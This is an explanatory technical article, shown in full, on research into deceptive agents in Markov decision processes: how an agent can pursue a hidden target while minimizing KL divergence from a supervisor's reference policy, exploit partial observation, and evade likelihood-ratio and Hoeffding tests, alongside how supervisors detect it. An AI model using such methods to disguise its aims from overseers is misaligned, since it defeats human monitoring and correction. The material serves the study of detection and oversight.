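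A supervisor might also have a list of suspect policies. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends the lemma to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. Adding all mixtures of the distributions in a set does not change the exponent. An agent that picks one policy from the list at random for the whole series of runs therefore gains nothing in the worst case, because a test's error rate against the mixture is the average of its error rates against the policies in it.

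If the supervisor does not know what the agent wants, it can use a test by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding that does not require Q. The supervisor records how often each outcome occurred, treats these frequencies as a distribution F, and flags the agent if D(F‖R) exceeds a threshold. With false alarms capped, the test's miss rate still shrinks at the same exponential rate, D(R‖Q), as the likelihood-ratio test's. According to *Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2017), the test is also optimal in a stronger sense, because its misses shrink fastest among tests whose false alarms shrink at a prescribed exponential rate.

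Hoeffding's test is less accurate than the likelihood-ratio test when runs are few. Suppose the supervisor applies Hoeffding's test to the number of visits to s₃ in 100 runs, with a threshold of 0.0192. The test flags 17 or more visits, but also 4 or fewer, because the supervisor does not know in which direction the agent will deviate. Its false-alarm rate is 4.4 percent, and it misses 19.2 percent of deceptive agents. The likelihood-ratio test misses 12.9 percent, with slightly fewer false alarms.

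Harsha and colleagues show that the square-root term in the expansion is always worse for Hoeffding's test than for the likelihood-ratio test. The gap grows with the number of possible outcomes. For a false-alarm cap of 5 percent, the factor z is 1.64 for the likelihood-ratio test. Hoeffding's test replaces z with the square root of a chi-square quantile, which is 1.96 for two outcomes, 2.45 for three and 5.49 for twenty.

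Observed frequencies never match R exactly, even when the agent is honest. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (2009) shows that, with N possible outcomes and n runs, chance alone adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to D(F‖R). For twenty outcomes and 100 runs, this is 0.095, more than twice the 0.0444 that the best deceptive agent in the four-state example contributes. The supervisor can raise the threshold to correct for this average, which is the same whether or not the agent is honest, but not for the random variation around it. For an honest agent, the variance of n·D(F‖R) approaches (N − 1)/2, so with twenty outcomes the standard deviation is about 3.1, compared with the 4.44 that the deceptive agent contributes over 100 runs.

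On the drone's route of 50 legs, almost every run is unique, so Hoeffding's test on whole paths is useless. *Feature Extraction for Universal Hypothesis Testing via Rank-constrained Optimization* (2010) describes this problem for any set of outcomes that is large relative to the number of observations. If the supervisor can assume that the agent's policy is stationary, it can count how often the next leg ends late from each of the 99 states in which the operator makes a decision. These counts retain all the evidence about a stationary policy, but the supervisor must still estimate 99 frequencies.

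Another remedy is to merge outcomes into a few groups, which lowers N, but the supervisor might merge the outcomes that would have exposed the agent.

### The effect of coarser observation

Merging outcomes, or losing detail about them in any other way, can lower the divergence but never raise it, by the data-processing inequality. In the four-state example, merging s₁ and s₂ does not change the divergence, because the best deceptive policy leaves their proportions unchanged. If the supervisor cannot tell s₃ from the less likely of these two states, the divergence falls from 0.0444 to 0.0225. If it cannot tell s₃ from the more likely one, the divergence falls to 0.0007, and the first-order estimate of the number of runs needed for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent rises from 104 to about 6,500.

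The supervisor also needs more observations to expose the agent when it cannot see the agent's actions. If the drone operator flies fast with probability 0.6 on each leg instead of 0.9, the supervisor needs an estimated 15 legs to detect the deviation when it sees the flight mode, and 218 when it sees only whether the drone arrived on time.

*Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2023) formulates deception under partial observation as a hypothesis-testing problem and shows that finding the agent's optimal policy is then NP-hard. In the intermittent-observation problem mentioned earlier, the supervisor misses whole stretches of a run instead of details of each step.

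These calculations keep the agent's policy fixed while the supervisor's view gets worse. An agent that knows what the supervisor cannot see may choose a different policy and achieve an even lower divergence. Suppose that in the four-state example α leads to the less likely of s₁ and s₂, and the supervisor cannot tell s₃ from the more likely one. The agent can then reach s₃ in a fifth of its runs with zero divergence. It takes β with probability 0.875, γ with 0.1125 and α with 0.0125, so the supervisor sees the less likely state in exactly a tenth of the runs, as it expects.

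## A 20-by-20 grid: the agent's problem as a convex program

The four-state example has a single decision, so one derivative is enough to solve it. Karabag and colleagues also study an agent that makes many decisions in a row as it moves on a 20-by-20 grid, starting in the top left corner. In each cell it can try to go up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. At the edge, moves off the grid have probability zero, and the other probabilities increase in proportion. In the starting corner, for example, an attempt to go right succeeds with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and otherwise takes the agent down.

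Some cells are green and one is red, and the agent can't leave a colored cell after entering it. The supervisor wants the agent to reach each green cell with probability at least 0.4. There can be only two green cells, since a run ends in at most one. The reference policy reaches a green cell with probability at least 0.9999, in the shortest expected time. The agent's goal is to reach the red cell with probability 0.3.

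The agent's policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are infinitely many choices to describe. Karabag and colleagues reduce the search to a convex program, which means minimizing a convex function of finitely many numbers (1,588 are enough for the grid) under linear constraints. Every local minimum of a convex program is also a global one, so a solver cannot get stuck at a policy that is best only among similar policies.

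### Where the agent should copy the reference policy

Once the agent has reached its target, it should follow the reference policy, because it has nothing more to gain and any further deviation would increase the divergence.

The agent should do the same in any set of states that the reference policy never leaves, if the target lies outside the set. Leaving has probability zero under R, so an agent that sometimes left would have infinite divergence. It therefore has to stay and can no longer reach its target. For example, suppose the reference policy ends with the drone circling a lighthouse forever. Once the operator has joined the circle, he can't fly to the harbor, so he may as well circle as instructed.

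The green cells are the only such sets in the grid. The agent has a real choice in the remaining 397 cells, called free states below.

### Why the agent visits free states only finitely often

The program will count how often the agent visits each free state, so these counts must be finite. They always are in the grid, because whatever action the agent chooses, it moves to each neighboring cell with probability at least 0.1 and so eventually reaches a colored cell. For the same reason, every policy in the grid has finite divergence.

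In other MDPs, an agent might be able to linger forever in a place that an honest agent only passes through. Karabag and colleagues prove that such an agent would have infinite divergence. Suppose the supervisor ignores everything except the number of visits to one free state s. By the data-processing inequality, this can't increase the divergence. Under the reference policy, each visit to s is followed by another with some fixed probability ℓ below 1, so the number of visits has a geometric distribution. Let M be the agent's expected number of visits, and M′ its expected number in those runs that visit s at all. Among all distributions on 1, 2, 3, … with mean M′, the geometric one has the greatest entropy. This leads to

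D(Q‖R) ≥ M·d( 1/M′ ‖ 1 − ℓ )

where d is the divergence between two coins used in the four-state example. As M grows, the factor d approaches log(1/ℓ), which is positive, so the bound grows without limit.

For example, suppose ℓ is 0.5, so an honest agent that reaches s visits it twice on average. If the deceptive agent visits s in every run, averaging 10 visits requires a divergence of at least 3.7, and averaging 100 visits requires at least 64.

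### Why a stationary policy suffices

With finite counts, the agent can ignore its history, as mentioned earlier. Let x(s, a) be the occupation measures (the expected counts of each action in each state) of any policy with finite divergence. The stationary policy that replaces it takes each action as often, per visit, as the original policy did on average:

Q(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′ in s

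This policy has the same occupation measures, so it enters the red cell equally often, and by convexity its divergence is no higher.

Consider a cell away from the edge where the reference policy always goes right. An agent that goes left there swaps the probabilities of moving right and left, 0.7 and 0.1, which gives a one-step divergence of 0.6·log(7), or about 1.168. If a rule based on its history makes it go left on half of its visits and right on the other half, the average divergence is 0.584 per visit. If it tosses a coin on every visit, it moves left and right with probability 0.4 each, and the divergence is 0.4·log(4) + 0.4·log(4/7), or about 0.331. The history-based rule makes some visits more conspicuous without benefiting the agent.

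In their proof, Karabag and colleagues treat every possible mix of the four directions as a separate action with its own fixed cost. The agent then minimizes expected cost under a constraint, a standard problem for which stationary policies are known to be sufficient. The researchers contrast their proof with earlier work on making an MDP's paths as unpredictable as possible, which is the special case in which the reference policy makes all paths equally likely. That work considered only stationary policies and did not prove that they are optimal.

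### The variables, the constraints and the objective

The unknowns of the program are the occupation measures x(s, a). With 397 free states and four actions, there are 1,588 of them, and each must be nonnegative.

They also have to describe a possible way of moving around the grid. The agent can only be in a cell if it started there or arrived from another cell. For every free state s, therefore,

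Σ x(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + ΣΣ x(q, a)·P(q, a, s)

The left side is the expected number of visits to s. The double sum, over all free states q and actions a, is the expected number of arrivals at s. The grid has 397 of these equations, which are called flow constraints because the same equations describe water in a network of pipes.

One more constraint expresses the agent's task:

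ΣΣΣ x(s, a)·P(s, a, q) ≥ ν

Here the sum runs over free states s, actions a and target states q. It gives the expected number of times the agent enters the target. Because the agent can't leave the target, it enters at most once per run, so this expected number is also the probability of reaching it. (If the agent starts in the target, the task is already complete.)

The objective follows from the chain rule. Each visit to s adds the divergence between the agent's and the reference policy's distributions over the next state. To write this in terms of x, define two quantities for each pair of states:

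u(s, q) = Σ x(s, a)·P(s, a, q)

v(s, q) = R(q | s)·Σ x(s, a)

The first is the expected number of times the agent moves from s to q. The second is how often it would make that move if it visited s equally often but followed the reference policy there. Their ratio u/v equals Q(q | s)/R(q | s), so the total divergence is

D(Q‖R) = ΣΣ u(s, q)·log( u(s, q)/v(s, q) )

with the sum over free states s and their possible next states q.

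After solving the program, the agent gets its policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total number of visits to s, as in the previous subsection. In states it never visits, it can follow the reference policy.

Patil and colleagues can plan backward step by step because their agent's objective penalizes divergence with a fixed weight. Here the agent's overall chance of success must meet a requirement, and no single cell determines that chance, so the program solves for all cells together.

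### The program for a single cell

In a small invented example, the agent stands in a corridor with the red cell on its left and a green cell on its right. Each move takes the agent to the intended side with probability 0.7 and to the opposite side with probability 0.1. With probability 0.2, the agent stays where it is and has to try again. The reference policy always goes right.

There are two unknowns, x(left) and x(right). The flow constraint is

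x(left) + x(right) = 1 + 0.2·( x(left) + x(right) )

so the agent makes 1.25 attempts on average, whatever it does. The task constraint is

0.7·x(left) + 0.1·x(right) ≥ 0.3

Under the reference policy, x(right) is 1.25 and the agent reaches red with probability 0.125. To raise that probability to 0.3, the agent needs x(left) = 0.292 and x(right) = 0.958. Dividing x(left) by their sum, 1.25, gives a policy that goes left with probability 0.233 on each attempt.

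| Next position | u, agent's expected moves | v, reference policy | u·log(u/v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.263 |
| Same cell | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Green | 0.700 | 0.875 | −0.156 |

The last column adds up to 0.106. Individual terms can be negative, but their sum for any state can't be. The coin-flip bound from the four-state example is also 0.106, since going left more often changes only the proportion of red to green, not how long the agent takes.

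### Proof that the program is convex

All the constraints are linear, so we only need to prove that the objective is convex. The objective is a sum of terms u·log(u/v), where u and v are linear in x because R(q | s) and P(s, a, q) are fixed numbers. It is therefore enough to show that u·log(u/v) is jointly convex in u and v.

Let g(t) = t·log(t). Its second derivative is 1/t, so g is convex for positive t. The term can be written as v·g(u/v). Now take two points (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂), and let (u, v) be their average with weights θ and 1 − θ. The ratio u/v is then an average of u₁/v₁ and u₂/v₂, with weights θ·v₁/v and (1 − θ)·v₂/v. Since g is convex,

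g(u/v) ≤ (θ·v₁/v)·g(u₁/v₁) + ((1 − θ)·v₂/v)·g(u₂/v₂)

Multiplying by v gives

u·log(u/v) ≤ θ·u₁·log(u₁/v₁) + (1 − θ)·u₂·log(u₂/v₂)

which is the definition of convexity. Replacing u and v by linear functions of x preserves it, and so does adding up the terms.

An optimal policy also exists. Since the expected visits are bounded, the solver can restrict x to a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set attains its minimum.

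The problem would not be convex in general if the unknowns were the action probabilities Q(a | s). Suppose an agent first chooses one of two corridors and then decides whether to enter the target from there. One policy always takes the first corridor and enters with probability 0.3, but would never enter from the second. Another policy does the reverse. Both succeed with probability 0.3. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that takes each corridor half the time and enters from either one with probability 0.15, so it succeeds half as often. Averaging their occupation measures keeps the chance of success at 0.3, because the agent still enters from each corridor on 30 percent of its visits there.

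The objective is nonlinear because the cost of going left depends on how often the agent does it. In ordinary constrained MDPs, each action has a fixed cost, so a linear program is enough.

Modern solvers can handle this type of objective directly. For each term, one adds a variable r with the condition r ≥ u·log(u/v) and minimizes the sum of all the r. The condition is equivalent to

u·exp(−r/u) ≤ v

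This condition describes a convex set called the exponential cone, for which there are specialized algorithms. The grid needs about 1,500 such conditions, one for each possible move between neighboring cells. Karabag and colleagues wrote their problems in CVX, a MATLAB toolbox for convex optimization, and solved them with the commercial solver MOSEK.

### How the agent reaches the red cell

The agent reaches red with probability 10⁻⁴ under the reference policy and 0.3 under the deceptive policy, which has a divergence of 2.662.

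Near the green cells, the agent does not try to reach red, because deviating there would increase the KL divergence too much. Instead, it deviates in its first steps by moving left. Karabag and colleagues point out that the agent can blame this on the randomness of the environment.

Small deviations of this kind add little to the KL divergence. In a cell away from the edge where the reference policy always chooses right, always choosing left adds 1.168 per visit. Choosing left one time in ten raises the probability of moving left from 0.10 to 0.16 and adds 0.018, about one sixty-fifth as much.

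The agent goes left to reach the left border, where the reference policy goes down, toward the red cell. There the agent can follow the reference policy, which adds nothing to the divergence. It deviates again only near the red cell, where it goes down with high probability to make sure that it enters. The program minimizes the divergence over the whole run, so it finds this plan without any explicit instruction to look for such regions.

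The strict reference policy follows an almost deterministic route, and Karabag and colleagues note that even the best deceptive policy is easy to detect under it. They therefore repeat the calculation with a looser reference policy, which reaches red with probability 10⁻³, and the divergence falls to 1.462.

They describe the agent as hard to detect in this second case, but it is hard to detect only compared with the first. By the rule of thumb log(100)/D(Q‖R), the supervisor needs about two runs to expose the agent under the strict policy and about three under the looser one. Under the looser policy, the deceptive agent ends in the red cell in 30 percent of its runs, while an honest agent almost never does. If the supervisor flags any agent that ends there at least once in ten runs, it misses the deceptive agent with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, and wrongly flags an honest one with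 probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0 percent.

### Comparison with the coin-flip bound

The coin-flip bound d(ν‖p) is the smallest divergence the agent could achieve if it could reweight the paths freely. The figures below are calculated from the reported probabilities.

| Reference policy | Chance of red, p | Bound d(0.3‖p) | Reported divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10⁻⁴ | 2.152 | 2.662 |
| Looser | 10⁻³ | 1.462 | 1.462 |

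If p is exactly 0.001, the two values for the looser policy agree to three decimals. In that case, the agent makes every route to the red cell 300 times as likely as the supervisor expects, and every other run about 0.70 times as likely. As in the four-state example, the supervisor can do no better than count successes.

The strict policy's divergence is 0.51 above the bound. One possible reason is that the agent cannot reweight the paths as the bound requires. Another is imprecision in p, since the bound is sensitive to p and Karabag and colleagues give it only as a power of ten. If p were 1.8·10⁻⁵, the bound would equal the divergence, 2.662. It is unclear from the published figures which explanation is right.

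### Tasks with several stages

The same program covers the temporal-logic tasks of the 2019 paper. In the preprint, Karabag and colleagues use a version of the grid where the supervisor wants the agent to visit a yellow cell and then a green one. The right move depends on whether the agent has visited the yellow cell, so the state must include more than the agent's current cell.

For each task, a finite automaton tracks the progress described earlier. The supervisor's task needs three states: yellow not yet visited, yellow visited, and task complete. The agent's task needs two, for whether red has been visited. Combining these with the 400 cells gives a product MDP with at most 2,400 states. When the agent moves to a new cell, the automaton states update according to that cell's color, and the move probabilities stay the same. Each path in the grid corresponds to exactly one path in the product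 MDP, so the divergence does not change. The agent solves the convex program on the product MDP, then follows the resulting policy in the grid while tracking the automaton states.

In this version, the deceptive agent follows the reference policy until it reaches the yellow cell. There, the reference policy goes left, but the agent tries to go right, because in the top right region the reference policy goes down, toward red. The agent uses the same strategy in the journal version, with a different region.

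The preprint also gives more precise probabilities. The strict reference policy reaches red with probability 3·10⁻⁵, and the divergence is 2.975. The coin-flip bound is 2.513, or 2.568 if the true probability is as low as 2.5·10⁻⁵. Rounding therefore can't explain the gap, so the agent must be unable to reweight the paths freely. This is expected wherever the reference policy always takes the same action. Away from the edge, the other three directions then have probability 0.1 each, the lowest any action gives them, so the agent can't make one of them rarer. Under a looser reference policy, with a probability of 7·10⁻³, the divergence is 0.899 and the bound is 0.883, a difference that rounding could explain.

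### Reference policies that only forbid actions

A supervisor may only care that the agent avoids certain actions. In an appendix, Karabag and colleagues consider reference policies that forbid some actions in each state and permit any policy that uses only the rest. The agent minimizes its divergence from the closest permissible policy, so its behavior needs to be plausible under only one of them.

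Allowing more actions therefore never hurts the agent, though it may not help. In the four-state example, a supervisor that allows γ as well as β lets the agent reach s₃ with zero divergence. Allowing α as well as β makes no difference. Every mix of the two reaches s₃ with probability at most 0.1, so by the coin-flip bound the divergence can't fall below 0.0444.

The program now has additional unknowns, the probabilities ρ(s, a) with which the closest permissible policy takes each allowed action. The objective as written is not jointly convex in x and ρ, although Karabag and colleagues remark that it is. Suppose the agent moves from a state to one of two others with equal probability. If it visits the state ten times and the permissible policy also gives each move probability 0.5, the state adds nothing to the divergence. The state also adds nothing if the agent never visits it and the permissible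 policy gives the moves probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Halfway between these two points, the agent visits the state five times and the permissible policy uses 0.3 and 0.7. The state then adds 0.436 to the divergence, but a convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them.

A change of variables solves the problem. Let w(s, a) be ρ(s, a) multiplied by the agent's expected number of visits to s. The w(s, a) must add up to that number of visits, which is a linear constraint, and

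v(s, q) = Σ w(s, a)·P(s, a, q), summed over the allowed actions

is linear in w. Every term again has the form u·log(u/v) with linear u and v, so the proof above applies and the agent can still solve its problem efficiently.

The argument for finite visits does not carry over, because some permissible policies may circle in an area for any length of time before leaving it. A long stay is therefore no longer evidence of deviation, so Karabag and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of visits.

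### What the method assumes

The agent must know the transition probabilities exactly, because they appear in the flow constraints, the task constraint and the objective. Karabag and colleagues contrast their approach with methods from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behavior. Some of those methods use the same divergence and don't require the transition probabilities, but they rely on sampled runs and gradual improvement instead of a convex program.

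An agent with a wrong model may miss its target. In the corridor example, suppose that a move to the left actually succeeds with probability 0.6 and goes right with probability 0.2. The policy the agent computed would then reach red in 27 percent of runs instead of 30.

The reference policy must also be stationary, at least in the product MDP, where it may depend on the recorded progress. If it changed with time, the agent would need a separate copy of every state for each time step, so a 100-step schedule would turn the 400 cells into 40,000 states. Karabag and colleagues consider the assumption mild because many supervisors only want to maximize the probability of completing their tasks, and stationary policies are sufficient for that.

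## San Francisco streets: comparing KL divergence with other measures of deviation

The flow and task constraints in the grid example do not depend on how the agent measures deviation, so the agent could minimize another convex function instead of KL divergence. Ease of computation alone is therefore not a reason to prefer KL divergence. Karabag and colleagues compared policies that minimize KL divergence with policies that minimize two simpler distances, to show that KL divergence helps the agent avoid detection.

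Both distances compare the agent's occupation measures x(s, a) with those of the reference policy, y(s, a):

L1 distance = ΣΣ | x(s, a) − y(s, a) |

L2 distance = √( ΣΣ ( x(s, a) − y(s, a) )² )

Neither distance depends on whether an action is common or rare. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the supervisor sees the choice. If the agent raises the probability of one action from 0.50 to 0.55, the L1 distance is 0.10 and the KL divergence is 0.005. If it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.06, the L1 distance is still 0.10, but the divergence is 0.059, nearly twelve times as much. If the reference policy never takes the action and the agent raises its probability from 0 to 0.05, the L1 distance is again 0.10, but the divergence is infinite.

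### The two environments

The first environment is a randomly generated MDP with 21 states, one of which ends the run. From each of the other 20, the agent can move to a few randomly chosen states among those 20 or end the run. The reference policy ends the run with probability 0.15 at every step, so a run lasts about 6.7 steps on average. The policy reaches the agent's target state with probability 0.30.

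The second environment is a street map of an area in northeast San Francisco, with a state for each intersection and an action for each road. Karabag and colleagues fitted a stationary reference policy to Google Maps traffic data to represent an average driver. The agent's goal is to patrol the intersection with the most crimes without attracting attention, like an unmarked police car. Each run starts at one of several intersections, chosen at random, and the reference policy passes the target in 28 percent of runs.

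In both environments, the agent must reach its target with probability 0.9. For each of the three measures, Karabag and colleagues computed the best policy and ran 100 simulations, each with 100 independent paths.

They also wanted to know what an honest agent's paths would look like if it happened to reach the target about 90 times in 100. They could not simply wait for this to happen. With a success probability of 0.30, an honest agent succeeds at least 90 times in 100 with probability of about 4·10⁻³⁶. So they built such records artificially, drawing each path from the reference policy's successful runs with probability 0.9 and from its failed runs with probability 0.1. (Both versions of the paper name the failed runs in both cases, apparently a misprint.)

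### Probable paths, improbable records

For every simulation, the researchers plotted the log-probability of the 100 paths under the reference policy. The L1 and L2 policies' paths were more probable under the reference policy than the KL policy's paths, but the KL policy's paths had log-probabilities closer to those of the lucky honest agent. In the preprint, Karabag and colleagues reported the same pattern in the random MDP for three reference policies with probabilities 0.30, 0.14 and 0.13 of reaching the target.

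The journal version keeps only the first of these and adds plots of the log-likelihood ratio. The KL policy had lower log-likelihood ratios than the other two policies in both environments, so its records gave the supervisor less evidence of deviation.

These results are compatible because the log-likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the paths are under the agent's own policy. Averaged over the agent's paths,

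−E_Q[ log R(ξ) ] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) = −Σ Q(ξ)·log Q(ξ) is the entropy of the agent's path distribution, a measure of how varied its paths are. The L1 and L2 policies had a smaller left side and a larger divergence. Their entropy must therefore have been lower, which means that they repeated themselves more.

An invented map illustrates the effect. Under the reference policy, a driver passes the target by the main road in 20 percent of runs and by each of two side roads in 5 percent, and takes a route that misses it in the other 70 percent. One deceptive driver triples the use of each path past the target, taking the main road in 60 percent of runs and each side road in 15 percent, and misses the target in 10 percent. Another takes the main road in 90 percent of runs, never uses the side roads, and also misses the target in 10 percent.

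| Average over 100 runs | Varied driver | Repetitive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −190.0 | −148.4 |
| Log-probability under the driver's own policy | −110.6 | −32.5 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 79.4 | 115.9 |

Each of the repetitive driver's successful runs looks ordinary, since the main road is the usual way to the target. But an honest driver who reaches the target arrives by a side road a third of the time. The chance that he would reach the target 90 times without using a side road is about 10⁻¹⁶.

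### Sanov's theorem

The same trade-off between the probability of a record and the number of similar records is the basis of Sanov's theorem, which Karabag and colleagues use to interpret their results. Suppose an honest agent makes n runs with N possible outcomes, and let F be the distribution of outcomes it actually produces. Any particular sequence of runs with these frequencies has probability

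exp( −n·[ H(F) + D(F‖R) ] )

The runs can occur in different orders, so several sequences can have the same frequencies F, but there are at most exp(n·H(F)) of them. For large n, the actual number differs from this bound only by a factor that changes like a power of n. Multiplying the number of sequences by the probability of each one cancels the entropy, so the probability of the frequencies F is roughly exp(−n·D(F‖R)).

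Over 100 runs, roughly e¹¹¹ sequences match the varied driver's frequencies, each with probability e⁻¹⁹⁰ under the reference policy. Only about e³³ sequences match the repetitive driver's frequencies, although each is more probable, at e⁻¹⁴⁸. An honest driver is therefore far more likely to match the varied driver's frequencies, but both events are extremely unlikely.

Now let A be a set of distributions, such as all those in which at least 90 percent of runs succeed. There are at most (n + 1)^N possible values of F, and none in A has a smaller divergence than the I-projection P* of R on A. Adding up their probabilities gives

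Pr(F is in A) ≤ (n + 1)^N · exp( −n·D(P*‖R) )

For sets like this one, the exponential rate is exact. Frequencies close to P* dominate the sum, since all others become exponentially rarer as n grows. This leads to the conditional limit theorem. *Conditioning by rare sources* explains that once we know the rare event has occurred, we should treat the I-projection, not R, as the source of the data.

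*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives a version that does not require a finite list of outcomes, so it can also cover an MDP with infinitely many possible paths. Given that F lies in A, the distribution of a single run converges to the I-projection. One of the paper's examples is the set of distributions under which some quantity has at least a given mean. This is exactly the agent's constraint if the quantity is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. For constraints on an average, *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the limit as an exponentially twisted version of the original distribution. Here this is the reweighting from the four-state example, which in the random MDP multiplies the probability of each successful path by 3 and of every other path by 1/7.

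*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) describes the conditioned runs as behaving like independent draws from the projection. This is accurate for any small group of the runs, but not for the total number of successes. When an honest agent in the random MDP succeeds at least 90 times in 100, it succeeds exactly 90 times in about 95 percent of cases, because each further success is so improbable. A deceptive agent with success probability 0.9 succeeds exactly 90 times in only 13 percent of cases. The experiment's artificial records vary in the same way as the deceptive agent's, because Karabag and colleagues drew each path independently.

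Those artificial records also explain why the KL policy came closest to the lucky honest agent. Let R* be the distribution from which they come, with a share ν of successful reference runs and 1 − ν of failed ones. For every policy that reaches the target with probability exactly ν, the formula behind the coin-flip bound becomes

D(Q‖R) = d(ν‖p) + D(Q‖R*)

The first term on the right is the same for all these policies, so an agent that minimizes its divergence from the reference policy also minimizes its divergence from R*. If it can reduce D(Q‖R*) to zero, as in the four-state example, it imitates the lucky honest agent exactly. Otherwise it comes as close as its control over the environment allows.

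In the random MDP, each action appears to lead to a single state, so all the randomness comes from the reference policy. An agent that remembers whether it has reached the target can then reproduce R* exactly, so any difference between the two in the plots would be due to chance.

In San Francisco the agent cannot choose where a run starts. Among drivers who follow the reference policy, those who happen to reach the target would have started unusually often at intersections from which it is easy to reach, and the agent can't copy that. Suppose there were only two starting points, equally likely, from which the reference policy reaches the target with probabilities 0.50 and 0.06. The average is again 0.28, but to reach the target in 90 percent of runs the agent would need a divergence of at least about 1.22, compared with 0.85 if it could also choose the starting point.

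### Whether the KL policy escapes detection

Karabag and colleagues conclude that, among the candidates, the KL policy is the least likely to be detected under the likelihood-ratio test. This ranks the three policies but does not say how well any of them is hidden. The coin-flip bound gives a lower limit on the evidence:

| Environment | Chance of reaching the target, reference policy | Bound d(0.9‖p) per path | Bound for 100 paths |
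|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDP | 0.30 | 0.794 | 79 |
| San Francisco | 0.28 | 0.853 | 85 |

For any policy that reaches the target with probability 0.9, the expected log-likelihood ratio over 100 paths is therefore at least 79 in one environment and 85 in the other. If the agent in the random MDP attains the bound, its ratio has a standard deviation of about 9. For an honest agent, the ratio averages −103, with a standard deviation of about 14. The two distributions barely overlap, so the supervisor would almost certainly flag the KL policy along with the other two.

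The supervisor would also need far fewer than 100 paths. If it watches ten runs in the random MDP and flags any agent that reaches the target at least seven times, it wrongly flags 1.1 percent of honest agents and misses 1.3 percent of deceptive ones. These rates are the same for all three candidates because they reach the target equally often. Choosing a better measure delays exposure only slightly. On the invented map, the first-order estimate at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is that exposing the varied driver takes about six runs, compared with about four for the repetitive one.

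Counting successes requires the supervisor to know the target, but after 100 runs the supervisor hardly needs that knowledge to detect the deviation. On a map with 100 intersections, the supervisor could flag any driver who passes some intersection at least 30 percentage points more often than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from its expected value, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest driver is below two in a million. The patrol car exceeds the expected frequency at its target by about 62 points, well above the threshold.

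The argument from Sanov's theorem does not help the agent here. Karabag and colleagues write that, given so many successes, the supervisor expects to see paths like those of the KL policy. But the supervisor must also consider how likely an honest agent was to succeed so often. A log-likelihood ratio of 79 means the record is about 10³⁴ times as probable under the deceptive policy as under the reference policy. Even a supervisor who initially thought only one agent in a billion deviates would conclude that this agent had deviated.

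The choice of test also favors the KL policy, which by definition has the smallest expected log-likelihood ratio, so only random variation could have made it do worse than the other policies. The simulations could have shown how much the agent gains by using KL divergence, but the paper only plots the results and gives no numbers for the gaps between the policies.

The ranking can change under another test. A supervisor who does not know the agent's policy might flag records with unusually low probability under the reference policy. On the invented map, an honest driver's log-probability over 100 runs averages −87, with a standard deviation of about 9. The repetitive driver averages −148 and the varied driver −190. Both are far outside the normal range, but this supervisor would find the varied driver more suspicious.

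The agent is easy to detect mainly because it must reach the target with high probability. If the required probability in the random MDP were 0.35 instead of 0.9, the lower bound would fall from 0.794 to 0.006 per path, and the first-order estimate would rise from six runs to about 800. About one honest agent in six would reach the target at least 35 times in 100 runs, so 35 successes would be weak evidence of deviation.

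## A vehicle avoiding dangerous ground: the trade-off between reward and detectability

In the grid and on the streets, the agent had a fixed task and looked for the least conspicuous way to complete it. An agent whose goal is a matter of degree, like the drone operator who wants to save his battery, must also decide how much to ask for. In the weighted problem of Patil and colleagues, mentioned at the start, it minimizes

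E_Q[total cost] + λ·D(Q‖R)

where λ is the price the agent puts on divergence and the supervisor sees both states and actions. The sums below stand in for the integrals in the paper.

### How the agent reweights its actions

Suppose first that the agent makes a single decision. Let ρ(a) be the expected cost of action a. The agent chooses probabilities Q(a) to minimize

Σ Q(a)·[ ρ(a) + λ·log( Q(a)/R(a) ) ]

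Now define Z = Σ R(a)·exp(−ρ(a)/λ) and a new distribution

Q*(a) = R(a)·exp(−ρ(a)/λ) / Z

Solving this equation for ρ(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

λ·D(Q‖Q*) − λ·log Z

Only the first term depends on the agent's choice, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(−ρ(a)/λ) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The lowest achievable value of the objective is −λ·log Z.

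Suppose a fast leg costs the drone operator one more unit of battery than a slow one, and the reference policy flies fast with probability 0.9. If λ is 0.558, the factor exp(−1/λ) is 1/6, so Z = 0.9/6 + 0.1 = 0.25. The operator then flies fast with probability 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, as in the earlier examples. His expected cost falls from 0.9 to 0.6 at a divergence of 0.311, and the objective is 0.6 + 0.558·0.311, or about 0.774. Flying slowly every time would reduce the cost to zero, but the divergence would be log(10) and the objective about 1.285.

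With several decisions, the agent applies the same formula at each step, working backward from the end. Let J_t(s) be the smallest value of expected cost plus weighted divergence from time t onward, starting in state s. At the final time T, it is just the final cost. Before that,

ρ_t(s, a) = c_t(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, q)·J_{t+1}(q)

J_t(s) = −λ·log Σ R(a | s)·exp( −ρ_t(s, a)/λ )

where c_t(s, a) is the immediate cost, the first sum runs over next states q and the second over actions a. The best policy at time t is R(a | s)·exp(−ρ_t(s, a)/λ), rescaled as before. Because J includes future divergence, the agent avoids states from which it could only reach its goal by behaving conspicuously.

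The exponential factor is never zero for a finite cost. The agent therefore uses every action that the reference policy uses, however costly, and no others.

### Why a deterministic environment makes the recursion linear

Computing J_t at every point of a continuous state space is usually impractical. One exception is a vehicle with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a Gaussian reference policy, where the best deceptive policy is also Gaussian and has an explicit formula. Patil and colleagues avoid computing J_t everywhere by assuming that the state and action determine the next state F_t(s, a) exactly, so that all the randomness comes from the policy.

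Let Z_t(s) = exp(−J_t(s)/λ), which is large where the agent expects a low cost. Under this assumption, the recursion becomes

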